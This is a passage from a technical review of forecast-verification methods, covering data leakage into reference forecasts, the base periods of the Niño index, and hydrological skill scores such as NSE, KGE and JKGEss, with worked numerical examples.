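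The fair correction also has weaknesses. Testing on data from 1999 onward, Risbey and colleagues found that the climate models beat the regression at predicting the start of an El Niño, but not the start of a La Niña. When they swapped the training and test periods, the pattern reversed. The models' bias was warmer in the second period than in the first, which had helped forecasts of a warming ocean and hurt forecasts of a cooling one in the original test. There were also very few events, so the result is weak evidence of whether climate models are good at predicting either.

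Developers have some reason to use the unfair method, because it indicates how skilful a model could be if its bias were stable, as Risbey and colleagues acknowledge, and because a short set of hindcasts may leave no years to set aside. Meehl, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of bias, drift, and trends in calculating anomalies*, compared three methods for predictions from a season to a decade ahead and found them roughly comparable. But forecast users need to know how skilful real forecasts can be. Much of the estimated value of seasonal forecasts to Australian farmers is based on hindcasts with unfair corrections, so farmers will probably get less skill than those estimates imply.

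### From corrected forecasts to reference forecasts

Risbey and colleagues tested the climatology used to correct a model, not a reference forecast. Their unfair method inflates skill because the test-period average leaks information into the model. Using that average as the reference forecast lowers the skill instead.

As an example of how the two combine, suppose the year-to-year variance is 1 and the climate mean has shifted by 0.5 since the training period. A model has an error variance of 0.5 after its bias is removed, but its bias has changed by 0.6 since the training period. Ignoring sampling noise, the reference has a mean squared error of 1.25 if it uses the training average and 1 if it uses the test average. The model's mean squared error is 0.86 with the fair correction, estimated from the training period, and 0.5 with the unfair one, estimated from the test period.

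| | Fair reference | Reference from the test period |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair correction of the model** | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| **Unfair correction of the model** | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Leakage on both sides raises the skill from its fair value of 0.31 to 0.50. If the model's bias had not changed, the same leakage would have lowered the skill from a fair value of 0.60 to 0.50. An evaluator who does not know how much the bias has changed therefore cannot tell whether leakage has raised or lowered the skill.

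The finding about blocks also applies to references. A climatology of the evaluation period still reflects the level the series had reached by then, even if it leaves out the target year or seven years around it.

Cheng and colleagues applied the sliding method to the climatology used in scoring. An anomaly in 1990, for example, is a departure from the average of 1970–1989. The first 20 years of the record don't have 20 earlier years to average, so they all share the average of 1958–1977. That average includes the years it is applied to, but no evaluated year uses it because the evaluation begins in 2017.

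A moving climatology can also create skill by itself if the score is a correlation. Meehl (2023) discusses measuring decadal forecasts as anomalies from the average of the previous 15 years, and warns of unrealistic skill when slow variations are much larger in the observations than in the hindcasts. This is probably because the evaluator subtracts the same moving average from the forecasts and the outcomes. If the forecasts, outcomes and moving average are uncorrelated, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.5, subtracting the average from both the forecasts and the outcomes produces a correlation of 0.33. Squared errors avoid this effect because the shared average cancels when the evaluator subtracts the outcome from the forecast.

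### Models trained on the evaluation period

A machine-learning model can learn about the evaluation period from its training data. If a model was trained on weather from 1980 to 2020, its hindcasts for 2015 may partly reproduce the 2015 data. Withholding 2015 prevents this, but a model trained on later years, as AIFS-SUBS was, still learns how warm the climate became. If the reference uses only data up to each issue time, some of such a model's temperature skill could come from information about the later climate.

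The safest solution is to score only dates after the training data ends. Cheng and colleagues did this with a statistical model whose training data ended in 2016. By 2022, the last year they scored, a reference updated every year includes five years of data that the model was not trained on. This is fair to the reference, but if the model's operators would retrain it every year in practice, the evaluator should too.

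An evaluator who uses a general-purpose forecasting model pretrained by someone else may not know which series were in the training data. If the developer gives a cut-off date, comparing skill before and after it can reveal possible leakage. Suppose a fair reference has an average error of 2 in both periods, while the model's error rises from 1.2 before the cut-off to 1.7 after it. The model's skill then drops from 0.40 to 0.15. The reference's error stayed the same, which suggests that the series did not become much harder to forecast, so leakage is a plausible explanation. Whatever the cause, only the skill after the cut-off (0.15) is evidence of how well the model will forecast in future.

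### Data as they stood at the issue time

A reference that uses only past dates can still contain information from the evaluation period, because the data for those dates may have been revised since. Health agencies, for example, receive many reports late, so their latest counts are too low and an epidemic can seem to decline when it is still growing (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*).

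In their illustration, 4 cases have arrived for the most recent date, and past delays suggest that about 40% of cases arrive immediately. The final count should then be about 4/0.4 = 10. Suppose the next count is 12 and a model had forecast 8, so its error was 4.

| Persistence reference | Forecast | Error | Skill of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count available at the issue time | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
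| Final count, from today's database | 10 | 2 | −1 |
| Estimate of the final count, made at the issue time | 10 | 2 | −1 |

The last two references forecast the same number, but only the estimate is fair, because it uses just the 4 cases and earlier delays. In practice, the estimate would often miss the final count. Johnson and colleagues found that their correction improved on the unadjusted counts in every case they tried, including COVID-19 in Germany and norovirus in England. The correction assumes constant delays, so a change in reporting, such as over a holiday, would make it less accurate.

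To use the data as they stood at each issue time, the evaluator needs data vintages, which are dated copies of the dataset. Both the model and the reference need to use them. If the model's hindcasts start from final counts while the reference uses the incomplete ones, much of the model's skill may come from the corrected data. If nobody kept old copies, the evaluator can drop the most recent, incomplete dates for both. This lengthens the lead time and does not account for later revisions to older dates, but it prevents the largest errors.

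### The moving base periods of the Niño index

Official climate indices can fail the test in a less obvious way. For many years, the US standard for El Niño was the Oceanic Niño Index (ONI), the three-month average departure of the Niño-3.4 temperature from its average over a 30-year base period. An El Niño is at least five consecutive overlapping three-month seasons with an ONI of 0.5 °C or more, and a La Niña is at least five at −0.5 °C or less.

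Forecasters at the US Climate Prediction Center once used the same base period for the whole record and replaced it every decade. As the ocean warmed, these replacements changed the classification of past events. *In Watching for El Niño and La Niña, NOAA Adapts to Global Warming* reports that the cool spells of 2005–06 and 2008–09 counted as La Niñas only after the base period moved from 1971–2000 to 1981–2010.

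The forecasters then switched to centred base periods. According to the NOAA Climate Prediction Center's *Description of Changes to ONI*, values for 1950–1955 are calculated from the 1936–1965 average, values for the next five years from the 1941–1970 average, and so on. This makes sense for classifying past events, because it compares each one with the climate of its own time. But the value for 2003 is a departure from the 1986–2015 average, so a climatological reference that always forecasts an ONI of zero uses 12 years of data from after 2003.

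Recent years do not yet have a centred base period. A University of Miami page on the index shows that all years since 2016 use 1996–2025, the same base period as 2011–2015. The zero forecast therefore changes from a centred average to a lagging one partway through the record, and becomes easier to beat if the ocean keeps warming.

In real time, forecasters measured the La Niña of 2016–17 against 1986–2015. This lagged reference made the event appear weaker than a centred average would have, according to L'Heureux, Tippett and colleagues (2024) in *A Relative Sea Surface Temperature Index for Classifying ENSO Events in a Changing Climate*. The US agency declared a La Niña, but Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, which requires a departure of 0.8 °C, did not.

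Each update of the base period also revises roughly the last 15 years of values. Gujarat Weather's *A Historical El Niño (2019-2020) Created by a Climatology Update* (2026) reports that the January 2026 update changed the winter of 2019–20 from neutral to a weak El Niño. The new base period was slightly cooler than the old one, so the update raised that winter's values, whereas long-term warming would suggest a downward revision. The update would have raised the Brier score of a 20% forecast of El Niño for that winter from 0.04 to 0.64.

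A month later, the Climate Prediction Center changed its official measure to the Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI), as the National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-05* (2026) announced. The new index subtracts the average anomaly of the whole tropical ocean, from 20°S to 20°N, and rescales the result so that it varies as much as the old index:

$$\text{RONI} = (\text{ONI} - T)\times\frac{\sigma_{\text{ONI}}}{\sigma_{\text{ONI}-T}}$$

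Here $T$ is the tropical average anomaly and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. Warming that affects the whole tropics largely cancels out. The National Weather Service's *Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)* (2026) gives the peak of the 2023–24 El Niño as 1.5 °C under RONI and 2.1 °C under the old index. Under RONI, 2019–20 no longer counts as an El Niño, so the Brier score in the example would return to 0.04. RONI also changes the winter of 2024–25 from neutral to La Niña.

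RONI depends much less on the base period, but it still needs vintages. L'Heureux and colleagues recommend updating the scaling factor together with the climatology, which would slightly revise old values. The tropical average is observed during the target season, so it belongs in the outcome and not in a reference forecast. A forecaster has to predict it along with the Niño-3.4 temperature. In tests with seven climate models, L'Heureux and colleagues found slightly lower skill for RONI than for the old index in the first half of the year, because the tropical average had been a source of skill. In the second half, the two were equally predictable.

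Two standard temperature datasets can differ by as much as 0.5 °C, which is the whole threshold for an El Niño, according to IRI's *ENSO Forecast* (2026). For hindcasts, it is safest to start from the temperatures instead of the published index, keep to one dataset, and subtract the average of the latest 30 years complete at each issue time. For a hindcast issued in June 2003, that would be 1973–2002. This doesn't exactly reproduce the data available at the time, since later versions of a dataset also revise old temperatures, but it keeps the later climate out of the reference.

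### When leaving one year out is defensible

Some records are too short to divide into reference and evaluation periods. Splitting 20 years of data in half, for example, leaves only ten outcomes to score, which makes the skill score very uncertain. A leave-one-out climatology forecasts each year from the average of the other 19, so all 20 years can be scored.

A leave-one-out mean can use years later than the one being forecast, but this does no harm if the series is stationary and the years are independent. Its expected squared error is then $s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n-1}\right)$, the same as for a mean of $n-1$ earlier years, because the order of the years carries no information.

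When a series drifts, the years before and after the target year give information about its level. The next table compares a leave-one-out mean over a 20-year period with a fixed mean of the 19 years before that period. Trends are in standard deviations of the noise per year.

| Trend | Error of the fair mean | Error of the leave-one-out mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
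| 0.05 | 2.09 | 1.14 |

At a trend of 0.01 the difference is negligible, but at 0.05 a leave-one-out reference hides nearly all the error that drift would cause in a real forecast. Livezey and colleagues found trends in US records that span 0.05. Which case applies is hard to tell from a 20-year record, because the standard error of the fitted slope is about 0.04 and a trend of 0.05 would often go undetected. The evaluator needs other evidence that the series is stable, such as a longer record from a nearby station.

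A leave-one-out mean also should not be scored by correlation, because leaving out a high value lowers the average of the remaining years. For the values 1, 2 and 3, the leave-one-out forecasts are 2.5, 2 and 1.5, and their correlation with the outcomes is exactly −1. The correlation is −1 for a series of any length, so a model with no skill can seem far better than climatology on this measure.

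## Benchmarks computed from the observations being scored

Hydrologists often score a river model against a series calculated from the same flows that the model has to reproduce, such as the average flow over the scored days. This observed-series benchmark is not a forecast, because nobody could have calculated it before the flows occurred. It can still be useful because hydrologists run many river models as simulations, which calculate the flow that past years' observed rain and temperature should have produced, to see how well the model represents the catchment.

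### The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency

The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), hydrologists' standard score, has the formula

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (s_t - o_t)^2}{\sum_t (o_t - \mu_o)^2}$$

Here $s_t$ and $o_t$ are the simulated and observed flows on day $t$, and $\mu_o$ is the mean observed flow over the scored days.

The observed mean $\mu_o$ has the smallest squared error of any constant forecast over the scored days, so the NSE is stricter than skill against a mean from earlier years. Suppose a river's mean flow was 3 mm a day in the past and is 2 mm a day in the scored period, with a variance of 1. The past mean then has a mean squared error of 1 + (3 − 2)² = 2. A model with a mean squared error of 0.5 has an NSE of 0.5, but its skill against the past mean is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

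A seasonal cycle or trend within the scored period makes the observed mean easier to beat, as it does any fixed reference. Schaefli and Gupta (2007), in *Do Nash values have value?*, describe a model of high mountain catchments that reached an NSE above 0.9 after a simple random search over its seven parameters. Using the mean observed flow for each calendar day as the forecast already gave an NSE of 0.85.

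The benchmark can also change what a model learns. With one river and one training period, the NSE's denominator is fixed, so the model with the best NSE also has the smallest squared error. But hydrologists often average the NSE over many series, and then the denominator differs between series. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, prove that the best forecast under this average is a weighted mean of the possible outcomes, which generally differs from the ordinary mean because it gives less weight to outcomes in which the series varies a lot.

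Suppose next year is equally likely to be dry or wet. On one day the flow will be 1 mm in a dry year and 5 mm in a wet one, and the sum in the NSE's denominator will be 100 in a dry year and 900 in a wet one. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 3 mm. The NSE divides squared errors by the sum in its denominator, so the dry year counts nine times as much as the wet one, and the forecast with the highest expected NSE is (9 × 1 + 1 × 5)/10 = 1.4 mm. The difference between the two forecasts shrinks for long series if the spread of the observations becomes more predictable.

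### Calendar-day means

In 1978, Garrick, Cunnane and Nash proposed a benchmark for rivers with a regular seasonal cycle: the mean flow for each calendar day over all the scored years. Schaefli and Gupta put it in the NSE's denominator in place of $\mu_o$ and call the result the benchmark efficiency. The next table uses their NSE values for three Swiss rivers. Its last column follows from the identity that relates skill against a fixed reference to skill against a varying one.

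| River | NSE of the model | NSE of the calendar-day mean | Model's skill against the calendar-day mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhone | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Lonza | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Drance | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The three models score about equally well on NSE, but the Drance model removes much less of the error left by the calendar-day mean than the other two do. Schaefli and Gupta's own benchmark efficiencies are lower, at 0.55, 0.62 and 0.22, and the difference is too large for rounding to explain. Perhaps they scored slightly different sets of days. The ranking of the rivers is the same in both sets of results.

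They also built a benchmark from delayed and smoothed rainfall, like the driver-based references described earlier, and applied it to three simulations that each had an NSE of 0.87.

| Simulation | NSE of the rainfall benchmark | Benchmark efficiency of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf River, Mississippi, 1948 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Leaf River, Mississippi, 1978 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Rietholzbach, Switzerland, 1987–2000 | 0.16 | 0.85 |

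The Leaf River model was fitted to data from 1948. Its NSE was the same in 1978, but it improved much less on a benchmark that estimates flow from rainfall alone. Schaefli and Gupta fitted that benchmark's three parameters (the share of rain that reaches the river, the delay and the smoothing) to the observed flow, so it is also an observed-series benchmark, though with so few parameters it uses little hindsight.

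When the record is short, each observation can contribute substantially to its own calendar-day mean. With $n$ independent years, the mean includes the target as a centred window of $n$ values does, so a forecaster who knows the true mean for every date again has a skill of $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.05 with 20 years and −0.25 with five. With a single year, the benchmark is the observed series itself and no model can beat it. If the mean comes from earlier years only, it is an ordinary climatology and a fair reference.

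### The Kling–Gupta efficiency

Many hydrologists now use the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2009. It compares three properties of the simulated and observed series:

$$\text{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 + (1-r)^2}$$

Here $\beta$ is the simulated mean divided by the observed mean, $\alpha$ is the same ratio for the standard deviations, and $r$ is the correlation between the two series. The KGE separates errors that the NSE mixes together. If a model has the right timing and variability but produces 5% too much water, its KGE is 0.95.

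The KGE has no built-in benchmark. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Technical note: Inherent benchmark or not?*, calculated the score of a constant simulation equal to the observed mean, which has $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$. Its correlation with the observations is undefined, and they set it to 0 because a constant does not follow the river's rises and falls. The KGE is then $1-\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.41. Several published studies had treated 0 as the boundary between good and bad models, which is too strict if the aim is to beat the observed mean.

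The remedy is to rescale the score so that the observed mean gets 0. With $M$, $V$ and $C$ for the three squared terms,

$$\text{KGE}_{ss} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{M + V + C}{2}}$$

With mean flow as the benchmark, a model with a KGE of −0.2 has a KGEss of 0.15. Knoben and colleagues warn that the rescaled score loses information. A model whose only error is 5% too much water scores 0.965 instead of 0.95, so the score no longer shows the size of the bias directly. If a benchmark already has a KGE of 0.99, a skill score of 0.5 against it is a negligible improvement.

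They also warn against judging KGE values by experience with the NSE. If a simulation's only error is a constant offset, the KGE is $1-|\beta-1|$, while the NSE is $1-(\beta-1)^2/\text{CV}^2$, where CV is the standard deviation of the observed flow divided by its mean. In one of their examples, a simulation that overestimates the mean flow of a steady river (CV of 0.28) by 39% has a KGE of 0.61 and an NSE of −0.95. In another, a simulation that overestimates the mean flow of a river with a CV of 5 by 97% has a KGE of 0.03 and an NSE of 0.96.

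Even after rescaling, a simulation can have a positive score and a larger squared error than the benchmark. Suppose the simulation is just the observed flows in random order. Its mean and variability are exactly right and its correlation with the observations is about 0, so KGEss is $1-\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.29. But its squared error is twice that of the observed mean, which makes the NSE −1.

### Thirty-day means inside the score

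KGEss still compares the model with a single mean for the whole period, so a model can score well mainly by reproducing the seasons. In *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric to Account for System Non-Stationarity* (April 2026), Jawad, Gupta and colleagues replaced that mean with one that changes over time and named the new score the Jawad–Kling–Gupta efficiency (JKGEss).

Their preferred version divides the record into consecutive sections of 30 days. Let $b^o_t$ be the mean observed flow in the section that contains day $t$, and $b^s_t$ the mean simulated flow in the same section. The score is

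$$\text{JKGE}_{ss} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{M^* + V^* + C^*}{2}}$$

and its three terms are:

- $M^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \left(1 - b^s_t/b^o_t\right)^2$, the average squared relative error of the section means over all $N$ days.
- $V^* = (1-\alpha^*)^2$, where $\alpha^*$ compares the typical size of the daily departures from the section means, simulated over observed.
- $C^* = (1-\rho^*)^2$, where $\rho^*$ is the correlation between the simulated and observed departures.

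If one section covers the whole record, the score equals KGEss. With shorter sections, more of the river's variation moves into $M^*$ and less remains for the other two terms.

The following example uses three-day sections to keep it short. The simulation matches every section mean but does not vary within a section.

| Day | Observed flow | Simulated flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
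| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 14 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |

The section means match, so $M^* = 0$. The simulated departures are all zero, which gives $\alpha^* = 0$ and $V^* = 1$. The correlation is again undefined, and setting it to 0 gives $C^* = 1$. The JKGEss is therefore $1 - \sqrt{2/2} = 0$, although the same simulation has an NSE of 0.57 and a KGEss of 0.76. On this river, a model needs to reproduce more than the slow variation to get a JKGEss above 0.

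As with KGEss, shuffling the days, this time within each section, would score about 0.29.

### The zero point with moving averages

Jawad and colleagues also tried a centred moving average in place of the sections, applying it to both the observed and the simulated flow. A simulation that reproduces only the benchmark then does not generally score 0, because applying the moving average to the benchmark again smooths it further, whereas averaging section means by section again leaves them unchanged.

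Take a flow that repeats the pattern 9, 18, 27, 18 every four days and a moving average of three days.

| Observed flow | Moving average, used as the simulation | Moving average of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15 | 17 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 27 | 21 | 19 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 |

The observed departures are −6, 0, 6 and 0, and the simulated ones are −2, 0, 2 and 0. The simulated departures are timed perfectly but are a third of the right size, so $C^* = 0$ and $V^* = 0.44$. With $M^* = 0.007$, the score is 0.53. If the flow instead alternates between 9 and 27 every day, the departures have the opposite sign, and the same kind of simulation scores −0.50.

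With a 31-day moving average, the benchmark's own score depends on how smooth the flow is. It is about −0.02 if daily flows are independent, about 0.13 if neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.9 that fades steadily as the days get further apart, and 0.99 if the flow is a smooth annual cycle. The first two values leave out $M^*$, which is small if the flow varies little around its mean. Real rivers combine fast and slow variation, so the score differs from river to river. An evaluator who uses moving averages should calculate it each time or use sections, for which it is always 0.

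### Tests on 15 rivers

Jawad and colleagues tested JKGEss mainly as a training objective, the quantity maximised when fitting a model's parameters. They chose 15 US catchments, three for each of five types: snowmelt rivers, arid rivers, rivers that respond to the rain of recent weeks, quickly responding western rivers, and quickly responding eastern rivers. The data run from October 2003 to September 2023.

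The years were ranked by total flow and assigned in pairs. The wettest and driest years went to training, the next most extreme pair to evaluation, and so on, until there were 12 years for training and 8 for evaluation. This gives both groups a similar range of wet and dry years. It also removes most of any drift between them, so the test does not show how a model would perform in a climate unlike the one it was trained on.

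The models were either conceptual models or LSTMs, which are neural networks with a memory for sequences. The conceptual models represent the catchment as two, three or five connected water stores and have 45, 79 or 111 parameters. The LSTMs have 5, 10 or 15 hidden units. Each model was trained separately for each river, once on KGEss and once on JKGEss.

With the five-store model and 30-day sections, the JKGEss was about 0.60 to 0.87 after training on JKGEss and −0.40 to 0.75 after training on KGEss. Nearly all of the difference was in $M^*$, and the other two terms hardly depended on the training objective. Models trained on KGEss simulated the right amount of water over 20 years but often the wrong amount in a particular month.

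The value of −0.40 is not very robust. After training on KGEss, the medians in the paper's supplement for the same model range from about 0.07 to 0.77. The lowest value is for the Middle Fork Eel River in California, where the score ranged from −0.74 to 0.47 (5th to 95th percentile) when Jawad and colleagues resampled the years. A few dry months probably account for most of this uncertainty.

Flow duration curves, which show how often the flow exceeds each level, give more convincing evidence because they do not depend on either score. After training on KGEss, the conceptual models generally underestimated low flows and the LSTMs overestimated them. Training on JKGEss corrected much of this error in both types of model, most clearly in dry years and arid catchments. High flows were about equally good with either objective, though slightly worse with JKGEss in a few rivers. The curves cover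 all 20 years, including the training years, and ignore timing, but plots of the daily flows also showed better low flows and recessions (the slow decline after a flood) with JKGEss.

Sections of 180 or 365 days gave results similar to KGEss or slightly better, and simulated low flows improved as the sections became shorter, down to 30 days. At 7 days or fewer, the results got worse in arid catchments and in the fast-responding eastern ones. With single-day sections, the models underestimated high flows in all five rivers that the paper shows in detail. The benchmark is then the observed flow, so there are no departures from which to compute $V^*$ and $C^*$. Moving averages of about a month gave almost the same curves as 30-day sections but needed far more computation.

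Jawad and colleagues used the evaluation years in two choices. They trained every model from ten random starting points and kept the run with the best average loss on the training and evaluation data. They also chose the 30-day length by comparing results on the same rivers, using curves that include those years. If the runs differed on the evaluation years only by luck, the best of ten would be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. Averaging with the training loss reduces this advantage but does not remove it.

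The selection applied to both objectives, but each model was chosen by its own loss, which improves its own score. This is unlikely to explain differences as large and consistent as those in $M^*$, but the published scores are still probably somewhat higher than they would be on years not already used.

### Low flows and relative errors

Jawad and colleagues attribute the improvement to a benchmark that accounts for non-stationarity, but another term in the formula, $M^*$, could explain much of it. $M^*$ divides each section's error by that section's observed flow, so errors in dry months count far more than they do in the NSE or KGEss.

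Suppose one section in twelve has an observed mean of 0.01 mm a day, the model simulates 0.05, and the simulation is otherwise perfect. That section contributes $(1-5)^2 = 16$, so $M^*$ is 1.33 and the JKGEss is 0.18, although the model was wrong by only 0.04 mm a day in one month. If the model had simulated almost no flow, the section would have contributed about 1 and the score would have been about 0.80.

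Training a model on this term therefore tends to bias it towards simulating too little water. If a section's flow is equally likely to be 1 or 3 in the same weather, the mean is 2, but the value that minimises the expected squared relative error is 1.2. This value resembles the weighted mean that Tyralis and Papacharalampous derived for the NSE.

For most rivers, training on JKGEss had little effect on KGEss. On the Trinity River in California, however, the KGEss of the five-store model fell from 0.88 to 0.71, and the error in total water rose from about 3% to 29%. On the Jemez River in New Mexico, KGEss fell from 0.89 to 0.68. Jawad and colleagues fixed the problem by adding the long-term term $M$ to the other three under the square root. A simulation that reproduces only the section means still scores 0, because its long-term mean is also right. They tested the revised score on three rivers,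 including the Trinity, and recommend it as the starting point for further work.

*A Gated Catchment Hydrology Model* (Jawad, Gupta and colleagues, October 2026) used this four-term version for 50 catchments. The median JKGEss was roughly 0.7 to 0.85 across the five types of catchment, compared with 0.87 to 0.95 for KGEss. The median simulated total flow was 2% to 4% too low for most types and about 8% too low for rivers that respond to the rain of recent weeks, as expected if relative errors still pull the simulations down a little. These scores cover the complete record, including the training years, and the choice among random starting points again used the evaluation years.

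Jawad and colleagues interpret the gap between the two scores as credit that KGEss gives for reproducing the seasonal cycle. The six-day example shows that this credit can be large, but part of the gap must come from the heavier penalty for errors in dry months.

The April paper tried removing $V^*$ and $C^*$, which made the simulations worse. But every version kept $M^*$ as a relative error, so these tests do not separate the effect of the moving benchmark from the effect of the division. Dividing the errors in the section means by one fixed number would separate them. The closest test in the paper applied KGEss to the logarithms of the flows, which also gives low flows more weight. That test produced flood peaks that were too low, so the moving benchmark may have some benefit of its own.

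### Diagnosing a simulation and measuring forecast skill

The hindsight in an observed-series benchmark is not a problem for training. The training data are all in the past and the benchmark is not an input to the model, so a model trained on JKGEss can issue real forecasts without leakage. The model's performance in the separate evaluation years then has to show whether the objective was a good choice.

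Observed-series benchmarks can also help diagnose simulations. When $M^*$ is large and the other two terms are small, as with the models trained on KGEss, the modeller knows to examine how the model stores and releases water from month to month, rather than its response to single storms. This is not visible in a combined score, so the terms should be reported with it. Hydrologists who want a wider comparison can use a set of simple benchmarks, such as the set Knoben proposed in 2024.

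JKGEss does not measure forecast skill, because the benchmark for the first day of a section includes the flows of the next 29 days. In the six-day example, a forecaster at the end of day 3 knows only that the last three days averaged 4. Using that average to forecast days 4 to 6 gives a mean squared error of 46.7. The section mean of 10, which was not yet known on day 3, gives 10.7. A model that is wrong by 4 every day has a mean squared error of 16, so its skill is 0.66 against the average of the first three days and −0.50 against the section mean.

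The score also requires simulated section means, which a five-day flood forecast does not have. An evaluator could join forecasts issued on different days into one long series and calculate the means from it, but the result would mix the errors of many forecasts. An ordinary skill score against persistence, or against a trailing mean that ends at the issue time, is better for forecasts.

A published NSE for forecasts is easier to correct. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the flow in the scored period and $m$ is the mean flow from earlier years, the skill against $m$ is

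$$S = 1 - (1-\text{NSE})\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\mu_o - m)^2}$$

In the first example, this correction raises the score from 0.5 to 0.75. It removes the hindsight, but a constant reference is still weak for a seasonal river.

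## Calculating and pooling the score

A skill score can be misleading even with a fair reference if the evaluator combines the errors badly. A time-varying reference makes large errors in some periods and small ones in others, so the averaging method determines how much each period affects the score.

### The ratio of averages and the average of ratios

Suppose a model has an average error of 1 in each of two equally long periods. The reference has an average error of 2 in the first period and 0.5 in the second.

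| | Model's error | Reference's error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Second period | 1 | 0.5 | −1.00 |
| Ratio of the average errors | 1 | 1.25 | **0.20** |
| Average of the two skill scores | | | **−0.25** |

The model's errors were smaller in total, so 0.20 describes the whole record better. Averaging the scores for the two periods gives −0.25 because a skill score cannot rise above 1 but has no lower limit. If the two forecasts swap roles, the scores become −1 and 0.5, which also average −0.25, so this method makes each forecast appear worse than the other.

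Shorter periods make the problem worse, because a poor reference is sometimes nearly right by luck. If persistence forecasts 20.0 °C and the temperature is 20.1 °C, its squared error is only 0.01. A model that was wrong by 1 °C then has a skill of −99 for that day, and it would take 99 perfect forecasts to bring the average skill back to 0.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, derives this bias for two equally good forecasts with independent, normally distributed errors. The true skill is 0, but the expected squared-error skill over $N$ forecasts is $1 - N/(N-2)$, which is −0.25 for 10 forecasts, −0.07 for 30 and −0.02 for 100. If an evaluator scores blocks of ten forecasts and averages the results, the expected average is still −0.25, however many blocks there are. The difference between the two average squared errors has no such bias.

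A good default is therefore to average the model's errors and the reference's errors over the whole evaluation period, using the same forecast cases for both, and to divide only once, after averaging. Publishing the two averages with the score lets readers calculate the difference themselves.

This default gives most weight to the series with the largest errors. If a small river should count as much as a large one, the evaluator can instead calculate one error ratio per river and take the geometric mean. In the example above, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, so the geometric mean is 1 and the skill is 0, whichever forecast is the reference. The identity that links skill against a fixed reference to skill against a varying one also holds for geometric means. Each ratio still needs a long record, because an error of zero in either part of the ratio would make the geometric mean zero or undefined.

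### Two islands with unforecastable weather

Dividing only once does not help if the reference ignores known differences between the samples. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrate this with an imaginary planet with two islands, where nobody can forecast anything beyond the local climate. The daily maximum temperature on each island follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is α on one island and −α on the other.

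Each day's forecast is an ensemble of 100 random draws from the island's own climate, unrelated to the weather that follows. The event is a temperature above zero. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days per island for each value of α and scored the two islands together, using the overall frequency of the event, which is always 50%, as the reference.

When α is 1, the event happens on 84.1% of days on the warm island and 15.9% on the cold one. Always forecasting the local frequency gives an average Brier score of 0.841 × 0.159 = 0.134, while the reference scores 0.25. The skill is 1 − 0.134/0.25, or about 0.47. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of α and adds a better forecaster, whose Brier score on each island is 20% lower than the local climatology's.

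| α | Pooled skill of the local climatology | Pooled skill of the better forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The earlier rain example had the same error, except that the climate differed between periods instead of places. As the islands' climates become more different, a useless forecast looks excellent and the better forecaster's real advantage almost disappears from the score. Hamill and Juras warn that this makes it harder to tell whether a change to a model has improved it.

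Two other common scores rose with α in the same way. One comes from the relative operating characteristic, a curve of hit rates against false-alarm rates. The other is the equitable threat score (ETS), which meteorologists use for yes-or-no forecasts such as heavy rain:

$$\text{ETS} = \frac{a - a_r}{a + b + c - a_r}, \qquad a_r = \frac{(a+b)(a+c)}{a+b+c+d}$$

Here $a$ counts hits, $b$ false alarms, $c$ misses and $d$ correct forecasts of "no". The term $a_r$ is the number of hits that random forecasts would get, so random forecasts should score 0.

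### Samples weighted by their variability

In another experiment, Hamill and Juras gave both islands an average temperature of 0 and changed the event to a temperature above 2. Forecasts on the first island were still useless, but those on the second had a correlation of 0.9 with the weather. They then raised the standard deviation on the second island, β, from 1 to 3.

| | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
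| Frequency of the event on the second island | 3% | 26% |
| ETS on the first island | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ETS on the second island | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| ETS of both islands pooled | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Simple average of the two islands | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The forecasters' ability hardly changed, but the pooled score more than doubled. Warm days became common on the second island but stayed rare on the first, so at β = 3 more than 98% of all hits came from the second island.

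A similar imbalance can arise at a single location when the series becomes more variable. If a model forecasts well in volatile years and has no skill in calm ones, its pooled skill increases when the volatile years become more volatile. The pooled score can also be too low, as it would have been if the good forecasts had been on the calm island. In Hamill and Juras's experience, overestimates are more common.

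### Scoring groups with similar climates

The remedy is to divide the samples into groups with similar climates. Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ of the $m$ samples, and let $B^f_k$ and $B^c_k$ be the average Brier scores in that group of the forecast and of the group's own climatology. Hamill and Juras give two formulas. One uses the local climatologies but still divides only once:

$$S_{\text{single}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{m} B^f_k}{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{m} B^c_k}$$

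The other calculates a skill score for each group and then averages them:

$$S_{\text{grouped}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{m}\left(1 - \frac{B^f_k}{B^c_k}\right)$$

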